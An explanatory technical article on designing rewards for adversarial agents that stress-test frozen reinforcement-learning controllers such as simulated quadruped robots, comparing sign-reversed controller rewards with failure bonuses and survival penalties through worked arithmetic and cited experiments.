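# Reward design for adversarial agents that attack reinforcement-learning controllers

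## What an adversarial agent is and what its reward decides

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program receives a number, the reward, after each action and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Engineers use this method to train controllers for walking robots, vehicles and game characters. The resulting controller is a neural network, and nobody can tell from its weights which situations will make the robot fall over or the vehicle crash.

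One way to find those situations is to train a second program, the adversary, to cause them. The adversary also learns by reinforcement learning, so someone has to write a reward for it. Depending on that reward, an adversary with the same pushes available may find a short run of mild ones that topples a robot, or it may only make the robot walk badly.

### A controller that walks on command

The running example is a four-legged robot that walks at the velocity its operator commands. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained such controllers in simulation for ANYmal, a quadruped from the company ANYbotics. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) later attacked a simple version of this controller, without terrain input, in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*.

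The state $s_t$ is the full condition of the simulated world at step $t$, including the positions and velocities of the robot's body and joints and what its feet touch. The controller receives only part of the state, called its observation. In the simple version, the observation consists of 48 numbers: three for the command (forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate), three for the direction of gravity, six for the body's velocity, and twelve each for the joint positions, joint velocities and previous joint targets.

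An action $a_t$ is a set of twelve target positions, one per joint, which a low-level motor controller turns into torques. The motor controller receives a new action every 0.02 seconds. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Here, "controller" on its own means a trained policy.

The reward $r_t$ scores each step. Rudin and colleagues compute it as the sum of nine weighted terms. The main terms reward following the commanded velocity, and others penalize motor torque, abrupt joint movements and knocks to the knees or shanks. The episode ends in a crash if the robot's body touches the ground. Otherwise, it lasts 20 seconds, or 1,000 steps.

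*Around the World* (2026), which describes a 270-gram quadruped, gives its main reward term as $3.0 \cdot \exp(-e^2/0.005)$, where $e$ is the gap between commanded and actual forward speed. This term is 3.0 per step for a perfect match, 1.82 for a gap of 0.05 m/s, and 0.41 for a gap of 0.1 m/s. The same reward function adds 0.2 per step for survival.

Training maximises the expected return, the discounted sum of rewards:

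$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and fifty steps a second, a reward two seconds away counts for about 37% of its value, and one ten seconds away for less than 1%. An adversary's reward for causing a fall that takes ten seconds to set up therefore adds almost nothing to its return at the first step.

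Rudin and colleagues trained their controllers, and Shi and colleagues their adversaries, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). In each iteration, PPO runs the current policy to collect a batch of experience, estimates which actions did better than expected, and makes several passes over the batch to raise the probability of those actions and lower that of the others. It gives no further credit for moving an action's probability more than a set fraction (typically 20%) from its value at the start of the iteration, which discourages large policy changes in a single update. *Unleashing Infinite Motion* (2026) still uses PPO to train quadruped policies, with the same 20% threshold and $\gamma = 0.99$.

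### Where the adversary can act

Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, survey attacks on trained controllers and sort them by what the adversary changes. For a robot or a game character the practical options are these:

- Sensor readings. Shi and colleagues let their adversary shift the robot's estimate of its own orientation by up to 3 degrees, about the peak error they measured in the real estimator on flat indoor ground.
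- Commands. The adversary takes over the joystick, within 0.5 m/s for speed and 0.5 rad/s for turning in the same experiments.
- External forces. The limits were 100 newtons on the body of the simple controller's robot, and 15 newtons on the feet when the target was a far more robust controller that had served in a DARPA underground robotics contest.
- The controller's actions, between decision and execution. A car decides to steer at angle $\alpha$, and the wheels turn to $\alpha + \epsilon$.
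- The body of another agent in the same scene. Here the adversary touches neither sensors nor motors, and can only move itself.

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) tested the last option on simulated humanoids that had learned two-player games by playing against earlier versions of their opponents. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The adversarial blocker never stood up, yet it won 86% of episodes, against 47% for a normal blocker. It won by lying in contorted positions that made the runner's network choose bad actions. When the experimenters hid the adversarial blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time.

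A false sensor reading matters only if it changes the controller's next decision, because it leaves the actual state unchanged. A push changes the state directly, so it affects everything that follows even if the controller's decision stays the same.

An experiment has to limit the attack to be informative. Shi and colleagues point out that a force of 10,000 newtons would knock over any 50-kilogram robot, so testing with one would teach us nothing. Within the limits they set, an attack through sensor readings, commands or forces alone could not make the contest-tested controller fail, but an attack through any two of them could.

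Access also covers what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the adversary can use the controller's weights, its value function (an internal estimate of future return) and sometimes its training reward. In a black-box attack, it can only observe what the controller does. Black-box access is enough for an adversary trained by reinforcement learning, because it only needs to see the consequences of its own actions. Gleave and colleagues gave their adversary unlimited samples of the victim's actions but no access to the victim's internals.

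### From two players to one

When both sides are free to choose their actions, they play a two-player Markov game. The game has a set of states, a set of actions and a reward for each side, and a transition rule $T(s' \mid s, a_{\text{adv}}, a_{\text{ctrl}})$ that gives the probability of the next state $s'$ from the current state and both actions. Such games are hard to solve in general because each side's best action depends on what the other will do, and the other can adapt.

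Freezing the controller removes the difficulty.

1. The controller's weights stop changing. In state $s$ it now picks $a_{\text{ctrl}}$ with fixed probabilities $\pi(a_{\text{ctrl}} \mid s)$.
2. The adversary picks $a_{\text{adv}}$. The chance of reaching $s'$ is then an average over what the controller might do:

$$T_{\text{adv}}(s' \mid s, a_{\text{adv}}) = \sum_{a_{\text{ctrl}}} \pi(a_{\text{ctrl}} \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_{\text{adv}}, a_{\text{ctrl}})$$

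3. The same averaging removes $a_{\text{ctrl}}$ from the adversary's expected reward.
4. What remains is one set of states, one set of actions, one transition rule and one reward. That is a Markov decision process, the ordinary one-player problem for which PPO exists.

(For continuous joint targets, the sum becomes an integral.) For example, suppose that in some state the controller takes a wide step 80% of the time and a narrow one 20% of the time, and that a sideways push topples the robot in 5% of wide steps and 50% of narrow ones. To the adversary, the controller is part of the physics, like friction, so the push simply has a $0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.14$ probability of toppling the robot.

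Attacks on sensor readings fit the same scheme, except that the controller draws its action from $\pi(\cdot \mid x')$, where $x'$ is the falsified observation. If the controller has memory, the state also has to include the contents of that memory. Otherwise, the odds of what happens next could differ between occasions with the same state and push. This case is common, since most of the humanoid victims had recurrent networks.

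A black-box attacker does not know $T_{\text{adv}}$, even if the simulator's physics is public, because $T_{\text{adv}}$ depends on the unknown $\pi$. The adversary therefore has to learn by trial and error. This setup assumes that the controller stays fixed during the attack. Gleave and colleagues argue that this is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults.

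The adversary and the controller can also be trained in alternation, each improving for a while against a fixed version of the other. Every update to the controller alters $T_{\text{adv}}$, so the adversary's problem keeps changing. Schott and colleagues warn that training can become unstable if the adversary changes too fast, and that a controller trained too long against one adversary can forget how to handle others. The usual purpose is a better controller or richer behaviour. In *An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining* (2026), for instance, simulated players in a league learned to lunge, dodge and dive from only the outcome of a game of tag.

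A middle course is to attack, repair and attack again. Gleave and colleagues retrained their runner against the adversarial blocker, which cut that blocker's win rate to around 10%. They then froze the repaired runner and trained a new adversary against it. The new adversary won at least as often as the first one had before the repair, but it had to trip the runner instead of confusing it.

### The reward is the attacker's to write

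In the one-player problem, the simulator determines the states and transitions, and the limits on the attacker's access determine the actions. The attacker chooses only the discount factor and the reward. Gleave and colleagues used the natural reward for a competitive game, which is positive at the end of the episode if the adversary wins and negative if it loses or ties. A robot walking alone across flat ground has no opponent and no score, so the attacker has to devise a reward.

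Nearly everything attackers have made up fits one general form:

$$r^{\text{adv}}_t = m_t + \sum_i w_i\, u_{i,t} - \sum_j c_j\, k_{j,t}$$

The main term $m_t$ is either the controller's reward with the sign reversed, $-r^{\text{ctrl}}_t$, or a failure term, which depends only on whether the controller has failed. An example of a failure term is a penalty of 1 for every step on which the robot has not fallen. The $u_{i,t}$ are auxiliary terms with weights $w_i$, such as a reward for tilting the robot's body. They guide the adversary's learning but are not the goal of the attack. The $k_{j,t}$ are penalties on the attack itself, with weights $c_j$, such as one for the size of a push. Some designers put such a penalty in the training loss instead of the reward, as Shi and colleagues did to keep their attacks smooth.

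The reward discussed here is the adversary's, and the controller never receives it. Reward poisoning is a different attack, in which the attacker tampers with the controller's own reward during training so that it learns the wrong thing. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats reward poisoning as a separate class and reviews a case in which random delays to the reward signal left agents playing Atari games at close to random level. Reward poisoning cannot affect a frozen controller, which no longer uses any reward, so Schott and colleagues leave such attacks out of their survey.

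### Two aims, two measures

An attacker may want to make the controller do worse or to make it fail, and Schott and colleagues write these as separate objectives. The first minimises the controller's return. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning, an early method, does this by giving the attacker the negative of the controller's reward. The second maximises a reward designed for a particular event, such as a car crash.

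Rewarding an adversary strongly for lowering the robot's reward may not teach it to make the robot fall. Under the reward in *Around the World*, an adversary that holds the robot 0.1 m/s off its commanded speed removes 2.59 of the 3.0 points available per step for speed tracking, but the robot can keep walking in no danger of falling.

Experiments report two measures that are easy to confuse. The convergence iteration is the training iteration after which the adversary's learning curve stops improving, and it reflects only the adversary's progress on its own reward, whatever that reward is. The attack success rate measures the effect on the controller, as the share of episodes in which the attacked controller fails.

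The number of iterations to convergence is also hard to compare across papers, because an iteration has no standard size. In *Unleashing Infinite Motion*, 4,096 simulated robots each take 24 steps per iteration, for a total of 98,304. Gleave and colleagues used 16,384 steps per iteration.

Success rates are easier to compare across settings, but they need a baseline. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), an attack on the observations of a small driving robot sent it off the track in 17 of 19 runs. The robot never left the track in 5 runs with random disturbances of the same size or in 20 runs with no attack, so the attack clearly caused the exits. In the penalty shootout in *Adversarial Policies*, opponents that moved at random or not at all already won 30% to 50% of the time, so a 50% success rate there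 would mean very little.

An adversary's training can converge without producing a successful attack. In the quadruped experiments of Shi and colleagues, the adversary with the sign-reversed reward converged at iteration 320 but did not make the robot fall. The most likely cause in such a case is that the adversary has found a maximum of the reward that does not correspond to failure. The learning curve can also go flat when the adversary is rewarded only for failures and never causes one, because it then has nothing to learn from. Sometimes no failure is possible within the limits set on the adversary. Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries for four-legged sumo wrestlers with the same sparse reward and the same 20 million steps as for the humanoids, but the four-legged adversaries performed poorly. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the ant-shaped body having fewer joint positions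 with which to mislead its opponent.

These cases look alike from the learning curve alone, but only the last is evidence in the controller's favor. A trained adversary gives a lower bound on a controller's vulnerability, so the controller may be more vulnerable than the attack shows. Shi and colleagues treated a failed attack as evidence of robustness after they retrained the contest-tested controller against their adversary and a new adversary could not make it fall. The inference has some support because the same method had made the controller fall before the retraining. If their reward had never produced a fall, the later failure would not have been evidence of robustness.

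## Reversing the sign of the controller's reward

The simplest reward for an adversary is the controller's own reward multiplied by −1:

$$r^{\text{adv}}_t = -r^{\text{ctrl}}_t$$

The adversary's and controller's rewards sum to zero at every step, hence the name "zero-sum". The designer doesn't have to choose weights or define what counts as a failure. If both sides use the same discount factor, their returns also sum to zero, so an adversary that maximises its own return minimises the controller's.

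Reversing the sign of the controller's reward suits an attacker who wants the lowest possible return. It may not suit an attacker who wants a fall, because the adversary earns more from a fall only if falling lowers the controller's return more than the worst walking the adversary could cause instead. Under some ordinary controller rewards, falling lowers the return less than that walking does.

### Origin in robust training

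In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues used the zero-sum reward to train more robust controllers. A controller that learned to walk in simulation will face floors and bodies that differ from the simulated ones. The paper treats each mismatch as an extra force on the robot. For example, unexpectedly high friction acts like a force at the feet against the direction of motion. An adversary can then learn to find the most harmful forces, without anyone listing everything that might differ. The idea comes from H-infinity control, a branch of control theory that designs for the worst disturbance instead of the average one.

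Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (RARL) trains the controller and the adversary in alternation. The experiments covered five simulated tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to running on two legs, and the adversary could push at chosen points such as the feet. With no attack at test time, the best RARL controller scored 5,444 on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner confined to a vertical plane, against 5,093 for ordinary training. On Walker2D the scores were 5,854 and 5,418, and on the hopping and swimming tasks the two methods were about level. The RARL controllers also coped better with changes to the mass of the body or the friction of the ground.

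The case for exactly opposite rewards comes from game theory. Let $R(\mu, \nu)$ be the controller's expected return when the controller follows policy $\mu$ and the adversary follows policy $\nu$. At the equilibrium of a zero-sum game,

$$\max_{\mu} \min_{\nu} R(\mu, \nu) = \min_{\nu} \max_{\mu} R(\mu, \nu) = R^*$$

On the left, the controller commits to a policy and the adversary then picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the adversary commits first. The order makes no difference as long as both sides may randomise. Suppose a robot can take a wide or a narrow stance, the adversary can push from the side or the front, and the controller's returns are as follows:

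| | Push from the side | Push from the front |
|---|---|---|
| Wide stance | 8 | 4 |
| Narrow stance | 2 | 6 |

A controller that always takes the wide stance is guaranteed a reward of only 4, and an adversary that always pushes from the front lets the controller earn up to 6. But if the controller takes each stance half the time, it averages 5 against either push. If the adversary pushes from the side a quarter of the time, the controller averages 5 with either stance. So $R^* = 5$.

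A controller that plays its equilibrium strategy gets an average return of at least $R^*$ against every adversary within the same limits, including those it never faced in training. This lower bound is the reason for reversing the sign. If the adversary were trained on a reward other than the negative of the controller's, the controller could learn to resist that adversary and still lose far more return to another.

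Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, note that alternating training is not guaranteed to converge to the equilibrium. They add that earlier work found RARL unstable even on linear-quadratic problems, which are among the simplest in continuous control. To address this, they start with an adversary that acts at random and gradually make it more rational, keeping its reward at $-r$ throughout.

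### What it guarantees against a frozen controller

Freezing the controller removes most of these difficulties, because only the inner minimisation over $\nu$ remains. This is the one-player problem from the previous section.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used this fact to attack sensor readings, in a method that later work calls SA-RL. The adversary sees the true state $s$ and outputs a shift $\Delta$. The algorithm moves $s + \Delta$ to the nearest permitted reading, the controller acts on that reading, and the adversary receives $-r_t$. An earlier lemma, which the paper builds on, shows that the best policy in this one-player problem lowers the controller's expected return as far as any attack on the readings can within the same limits.

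The guarantee covers the exact solution. Zhang and colleagues approximated it with a neural network trained by PPO, so they put "optimal" in quotation marks. They tried many hyperparameter settings and reported the lowest return they obtained.

The learned attack still beat five alternatives on all four tasks they tested. The table gives average returns for ordinary PPO controllers, with a strong earlier attack called Robust Sarsa for comparison:

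| Task | No attack | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 489 | −660 |

On Ant (a four-legged body) and HalfCheetah, the earlier attack made the controller stop moving, which left it with a small positive return. SA-RL made it run backwards. This is the better result if the attacker wants the lowest return, but the robot has not fallen over. The adversary also had to keep the episode going to collect that many negative rewards.

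A small grid world from the same paper is a clearer example. The agent earns +1 for reaching a target, which ends the game, and −1 each time it enters a trap, which does not. The best adversary keeps the agent from the target and leads it into a trap again and again, so without discounting, the agent's total reward falls without limit. Even if the adversary could end the game at a trap, it would have no reason to.

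Zhang and colleagues also trained controllers in alternation with such adversaries. Their most robust version for Ant, which had a memory and an extra smoothness term, had a return of 3,765 under the worst of six kinds of attack, compared with −872 for the ordinary controller. Without an attack, it scored 5,359, slightly below the ordinary controller's 5,687.

### Still the usual choice in adversarial training

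The zero-sum reward is still standard when the goal is a better controller. *UACER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the adversary's reward as the negative of the controller's and averages several estimates of future return in an attempt to steady the training. A follow-up, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), calls RARL a dominant paradigm and starts from the same reward, then adds a term that makes the adversary ease off when the robot is already unstable. The two papers share their authors, so they count as one piece of evidence.

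*CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also defines the attacker's goal as minimizing the victim's total reward over the episode. The attack alters camera images using gradients through the victim's own network, without training an adversary. Because the true reward can't be differentiated through the environment, the attack lowers the victim's estimate of its future return instead. On a simulated walking task, this cut the victim's score by 26%.

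Continuing to use the sign-reversed reward makes sense for training, because the developer wants a high return under disturbance and the minimax floor is a lower bound on return. A tester looking for falls needs a link between low return and falling, which the minimax argument does not establish.

### When a fall beats bad walking

Whether that link exists is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the adversary has the robot in a state where it can bring about either of two outcomes. It can keep the robot upright but walking badly, so that the controller earns $r$ per step for $H$ more steps. Or it can make the robot fall, which ends the episode, so that the controller earns nothing more. Under bad walking, the controller's remaining return is

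$$r + \gamma r + \gamma^2 r + \dots + \gamma^{H-1} r = r\,\frac{1-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}$$

The adversary's return has the opposite sign, so the adversary compares

$$-r\,\frac{1-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma} \quad \text{with} \quad 0$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 500$ (ten seconds at fifty steps per second), $\gamma^H$ is 0.0066 and the fraction is 99.3.

If bad walking earns the controller $r = -0.5$ per step, keeping the robot upright is worth $+49.7$ to the adversary and a fall is worth 0. The adversary therefore does best to prevent a fall, and might even learn to steady a robot that is about to tip over. At $r = +0.5$, keeping the robot upright is worth $-49.7$, so the adversary should seek a fall.

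The sign of $r$ alone determines the direction of the preference. The horizon and the discount factor change only its strength. With $H = 50$, for instance, the 49.7 shrinks to 19.7.

The relevant $r$ is the lowest reward per step the adversary can hold the controller to, which may be far below what it earns undisturbed. A controller that normally earns +1 per step still belongs to the first case if the adversary's permitted pushes can hold it to −0.5.

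Adding 1 per step for staying upright would turn $r = -0.5$ into $r = +0.5$. Good walking would still rank above bad walking, but the zero-sum adversary would switch from keeping the robot upright to making it fall. The controller's incentive would change in the opposite direction, because at a steady −0.5 per step it would do better to fall at once and stop the losses. This is a known problem in training, and one common fix is to clip negative totals, so that the controller receives 0 on any step where the reward terms sum to less than zero.

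Clipping also gives the adversary the same reward, 0, for a fall as for any walking bad enough to be clipped, so which one it learns depends on which one it finds. Bad walking is probably easier to find, because the adversary can approach it gradually, with each loss in speed tracking immediately increasing its reward. The incentive to cause a fall is also weak just above the clipping point. If the robot still receives 0.01 per step, making it fall gains the adversary only about 1.0 over the next 500 steps.

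A penalty for falling in the controller's reward can restore the preference for a fall. If the controller loses $P$ once when it falls, the adversary gains $P$, and it prefers the fall when

$$P > |r|\,\frac{1-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}$$

At $r = -0.5$ without clipping, $P$ has to exceed 49.7. A $P$ of 50 is enough for an episode of any length, because the threshold can never exceed $|r|/(1-\gamma)$. If the fall takes $k$ steps to cause, the adversary discounts $P$ but also collects reward for bad walking until then. The threshold then depends on $H - k$ instead of $H$, and for a fall that takes 100 steps it drops to 49.1. With clipped totals, any positive penalty breaks the tie, provided the code adds it after the clipping.

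Some controller rewards contain such a term. Modulabs' *H1 RewardsCfg 설정*, a repost of settings for a humanoid in the Isaac Lab simulation framework, includes a termination penalty with a weight of −200. With the discount and horizon used above, this penalty outweighs bad walking as long as the other weighted terms sum to at least about −2.0 per step. Reversing this reward therefore gives an attacker a strong incentive to cause falls without having to add one.

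### Three tasks that fit the arithmetic

In the pole-balancing task, the controller earns 1 for every step the pole stays up, and the episode ends when it falls. Reversing the sign gives the adversary −1 per step until the pole falls and nothing afterwards, which is equivalent to a survival penalty. Pinto and colleagues describe their adversary as earning reward only when the controller fails, which is roughly accurate for this task. The adversary they trained pushed the pole further in the direction it was already leaning.

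Walker-Run, a two-legged running task, gives similar results. Wu and colleagues (2026) plotted the states the robot passed through during zero-sum training. Many had a low torso, poor balance and almost no forward speed, so the robot was often collapsing. In the DeepMind Control Suite, the usual source of this task, the reward per step lies between 0 and 1, so an adversary can't lower the reward more by making the robot walk badly than by keeping it on the ground. That would explain the collapses, although Wu and colleagues attribute them to the strength of the disturbances.

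In Ant and HalfCheetah, by contrast, running backwards earns the controller a negative reward, so a zero-sum adversary that can make the robot run backwards gains nothing by stopping it.

### Does the quadruped's reward go negative?

Shi and colleagues attacked a quadruped controller trained with the public code of Rudin and colleagues, so it matters which signs the reward in that code can take. None of the reward's nine terms penalises a fall, so a controller that falls loses only the rewards it would have received afterwards.

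The two tracking terms apply $\phi(x) = \exp(-\|x\|^2/0.25)$ to the errors in speed and turning rate, with weights of 1 and 0.5, so they cannot be negative. The total is negative only when the penalties exceed what remains of the tracking reward, which can easily happen. In an invented example, the command is to walk straight ahead at 0.4 m/s, but the adversary makes the robot drift backwards at 0.4 m/s and turn at 1 rad/s, while its body moves vertically at 0.3 m/s and each of its twelve joints exerts 40 newton-metres.

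- Speed tracking: $\exp(-0.8^2/0.25) = 0.08$
- Turning: $0.5 \exp(-1^2/0.25) = 0.01$
- Vertical motion: $-4 \times 0.3^2 = -0.36$
- Joint torques: $-0.00002 \times 12 \times 40^2 = -0.38$

These four terms sum to about −0.66. The remaining terms are mostly penalties and would usually lower the total further. Rudin and colleagues multiply every weight by the length of a step, 0.02 seconds, so the reward is about −0.013 per step. Over 500 steps, the adversary would gain about 1.3 by keeping this robot upright and 0 by making it fall. A one-off fall penalty of just over 1.3 would make the fall more rewarding for the adversary.

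All of this assumes that the reward total at each step is not clipped. The paper by Rudin and colleagues does not mention clipping, but LeggedGym-Ex, a codebase that appears to derive from theirs, has a switch named `only_positive_rewards`. According to LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions*, the switch raises any negative step total to 0, and *legged_robot_config.py* lists it as on by default. This suggests, but does not prove, that the original public code also clips.

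The episode's time limit makes little difference. Rudin and colleagues distinguish between a robot that falls and one that runs out of time. When time runs out, their training code adds an estimate of the rewards the robot would have earned if the episode had continued. If an adversary's training does the same, $H$ is effectively infinite, and the 49.7 in the earlier example becomes 50.

### The explanation for the failed attack

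Shi and colleagues' zero-sum adversary never made the robot fall. They argue that many terms in the controller's reward exist to shape its gait, so reversing the reward directs the adversary towards poor task performance. The robot tracked velocity poorly and its torques increased. A fall gave a reward of 0, so the adversary gained more reward by making the controller walk badly and incur penalties.

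This is the case of negative $r$ without clipping, and the derivation supports the explanation, since the adversary would get more reward by avoiding the fall if the totals were negative. We only infer from the explanation that they were negative. That inference would be wrong if the adversary's reward was the negative of a clipped total. Bad walking would then have given the adversary the same reward as a fall, and it might have settled on bad walking because it found that first.

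The observed behaviour fits both accounts, because an adversary would produce large torques and poor tracking whether it was driving the total far below zero or down to a clipping point. A third possibility is that the totals stayed positive, so that a fall was the best outcome, but the adversary never learned to cause one. Falls were possible, because an adversary with a different reward caused them.

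Logging the controller's total reward at each step of the attack, before and after any clipping, would show which explanation is right. A second run with a fall penalty above the threshold might also show this. If the adversary still caused no falls, the problem would be in how it learns rather than in which outcomes its reward favors.

### Terms that outweigh the fall

Even when a fall is the adversary's best outcome, it may be able to get most of the reward without causing one. For the small quadruped in *Around the World*, the sum of the speed-tracking and survival terms is never negative, so a zero-sum adversary that reversed the sign of only these two terms should do best by causing a fall.

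Holding the robot 0.1 m/s off its commanded speed, however, cuts their sum from 3.2 to 0.61 per step, which gains the adversary about 258 over 500 steps. Making the robot fall as well would add only about 60. The adversary can therefore get over four-fifths of the possible gain by making the robot walk too slowly or too fast, and it receives this reward from the first successful push. If trying to make the robot fall interferes with this steady reward, the adversary may stop trying.

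Smoothness terms, such as the penalties on abrupt joint movements in the reward of Rudin and colleagues, also divert the adversary from making the robot fall. An adversary that falsifies sensor readings can increase these penalties by making the readings flicker, so that the controller keeps correcting errors that do not exist. The motors would work harder and the gait would look rough, but the robot might be no closer to falling. Shi and colleagues point out that performance objectives such as tracking accuracy often dominate the rewards of legged robots, and that minimising them need not cause a catastrophic failure.

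### Attackers who do not know the reward

A zero-sum adversary needs the controller's reward at every training step. Zhang and colleagues describe SA-RL as a black-box attack, which they consider an advantage, because it needs no gradients from the controller's network. But their algorithm still records $r_t$ after every action. This is easy in a standard benchmark, where the simulator provides the reward.

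A deployed robot does not compute its training reward, which exists only in the developer's code. To reconstruct the reward used by Rudin and colleagues, an outsider would need its nine formulas and their weights, plus measurements of joint torques, joint accelerations and the time each foot spends in the air. The outsider could substitute something observable, but the game would then not be exactly zero-sum, and the guarantee of a worst-case return would no longer hold.

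The loss may not matter much to an attacker who wants a fall. Suppose the outsider guesses only that the robot earns reward for following its commands, and so reverses only the two tracking terms. Those terms are always positive, so the adversary earns more from a fall than from any kind of walking, though only slightly more once tracking is already poor. In the invented case above, the tracking terms total about 0.17 over 500 steps, so the adversary gains about 0.17 from a fall. If an insider reversed the complete, unclipped reward, the adversary would instead gain 1.3 by keeping the same robot upright.

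## Rewarding the failure itself

An outsider who cannot reconstruct a robot's training reward can still see the robot fall. If the adversary is rewarded only for failures, it gains nothing from making the robot walk badly unless the robot falls.

The term is commonly either a bonus $B$, which the adversary receives once, when the controller fails, or a survival penalty, which subtracts 1 from the adversary's reward at every step the controller has not failed. Shi and colleagues used the survival penalty for their quadruped attacks. They defined a failure as either a fall or a collision of the robot's main body, which carries most of the weight and the sensors.

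### A penalty that works like a bonus

The bonus is a single payment and the survival penalty is a long series of costs, but discounting makes them almost the same thing. Suppose the robot falls at step $T$, so that the adversary pays 1 at every step from 0 to $T-1$. The adversary's return is

$$-(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}) = -\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma} = -\frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^T\,\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

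The term $-1/(1-\gamma)$ is a constant that the adversary cannot change. The rest is what a bonus of size $1/(1-\gamma)$, received at step $T$, is worth at the start of the episode. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the survival penalty is therefore a bonus of 100 with 100 subtracted from every return:

| The robot falls at | Survival penalty | Bonus of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 50 | −39.5 | 60.5 |
| Step 200 | −86.6 | 13.4 |
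| Never | −100 | 0 |

Subtracting a constant doesn't change which attack is best. This also holds for attacks that succeed only some of the time, because their expected returns shift by the same 100. So over an unlimited horizon, the two terms produce the same ranking of attacks.

The sizes do matter once the reward contains other terms. Replacing a survival penalty of 1 with a bonus of 1 makes a fall worth a hundredth of what it was, while the other terms keep their weights.

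Both terms favour early falls, sometimes at the expense of reliable ones. An attack that always topples the robot at step 200 earns 13.4 of the 100 bonus after discounting. An attack that topples it at step 50 in 30% of episodes, and never in the rest, earns $0.3 \times 60.5 = 18.2$ on average. Training will therefore favour the unreliable attack. With $\gamma = 0.999$ the ranking reverses, since the reliable attack earns 82% of the bonus and the unreliable one averages 29%. A tester who cares mainly about the success rate should probably raise the discount factor before changing anything else in the reward.

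The adversaries trained by Shi and colleagues were quick. For comparison, the researchers gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simple quadruped controller with a joystick. Three succeeded, taking 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds on average. An adversary with similar limits on what it could see and do needed 1.38 seconds. Its reward also included auxiliary terms, so its speed can't be attributed to the survival penalty alone.

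### When the episode runs out of time

The equivalence assumes that the penalties continue forever if the robot never falls. But simulated episodes have a time limit, and if the training code treats a timeout like a fall, the penalties end there too. The adversary then gets the same return whether the robot falls at the time limit or is still standing. The bonus is safer here because the adversary receives no bonus for a timeout.

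This can change which attack is best. Take a limit of 200 steps, $\gamma = 0.99$, and a choice between a certain fall at step 150 and a 30% chance of a fall at step 50:

| Failure term | Certain fall at step 150 | 30% chance of a fall at step 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 100 | 22.1 | 18.2 |
| Survival penalty, unlimited horizon | −77.9 | −81.8 |
| Survival penalty, timeout treated as a fall | −77.9 | −72.5 |

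The unreliable attack scores better only in the last row, because the 70% of episodes in which the robot survives now carry a penalty of 86.6 each instead of 100.

In a 1,000-step episode the distortion is negligible at the start, where $\gamma^{1000}$ is about 0.00004, but it grows towards the end. With 50 steps left, a robot that stays up lowers the adversary's discounted return by only another 39.5, so the incentive to topple it is about 60% smaller than at the start.

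Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, call this treatment of timeouts a common mistake. Their remedy, which the quadruped code of Rudin and colleagues also uses, concerns the target $y$ towards which training moves the estimated value of a state:

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself ended the episode} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat{v}(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a timeout} \end{cases}$$

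Here $\hat{v}(s')$ is the estimated return from the next state. For an adversary with a survival penalty, a fall ends the penalties, while a timeout adds an estimate of the penalties still to come. The same rule covers any other reset that isn't a failure. For instance, if the simulator resets a robot that walks off the edge of the terrain, an adversary without this correction could learn to steer the robot off the edge instead of toppling it.

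For tasks that really do last a fixed time, Pardo and colleagues instead include the remaining time in the agent's observation. This lets the agent plan for the deadline, but it would not restore the equivalence between penalty and bonus, because the penalties would still stop at the deadline.

The evidence for the correction comes from controllers, not adversaries. With the correction, a simulated one-legged hopper trained in 200-step episodes learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps. Rudin and colleagues found that the correction raised the total reward of their quadruped controllers by roughly 10% to 20%. The same error should affect an adversary trained with the same kind of code, and it matters more with the survival penalty than with a bonus.

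### Nothing to learn before the first failure

Until the adversary causes a failure, every episode is worth 0 under the bonus and −100 under the survival penalty, whatever the adversary did, so PPO finds no action that did better than expected. The survival penalty looks like a dense reward because a number arrives at every step. But it is the same number every time, and it carries no information until it stops. (A sign-reversed reward doesn't have this problem, as any drop in walking quality changes it.)

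The adversary therefore has to cause its first failure by chance, which may not happen against a decent controller. Shi and colleagues tried four kinds of random push on the simple quadruped controller: a constant push, pushes that changed every two seconds, pushes of maximum strength in random directions, and short impacts. None caused a fall in 1,000 trials, while a trained adversary with the same force limits caused one every time.

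Zero falls in 1,000 trials is compatible with a true fall rate of up to about 0.3%. At that rate, a simulator running 4,096 robots at once would produce about 12 falls per round of episodes, which might be enough for the adversary to start learning. If the rate were one in a million, the same simulator would need about 244 rounds to produce a single fall. An untrained adversary may cause falls less often than the random tests, because it draws a new push every 0.02 seconds and most of these pushes cancel out.

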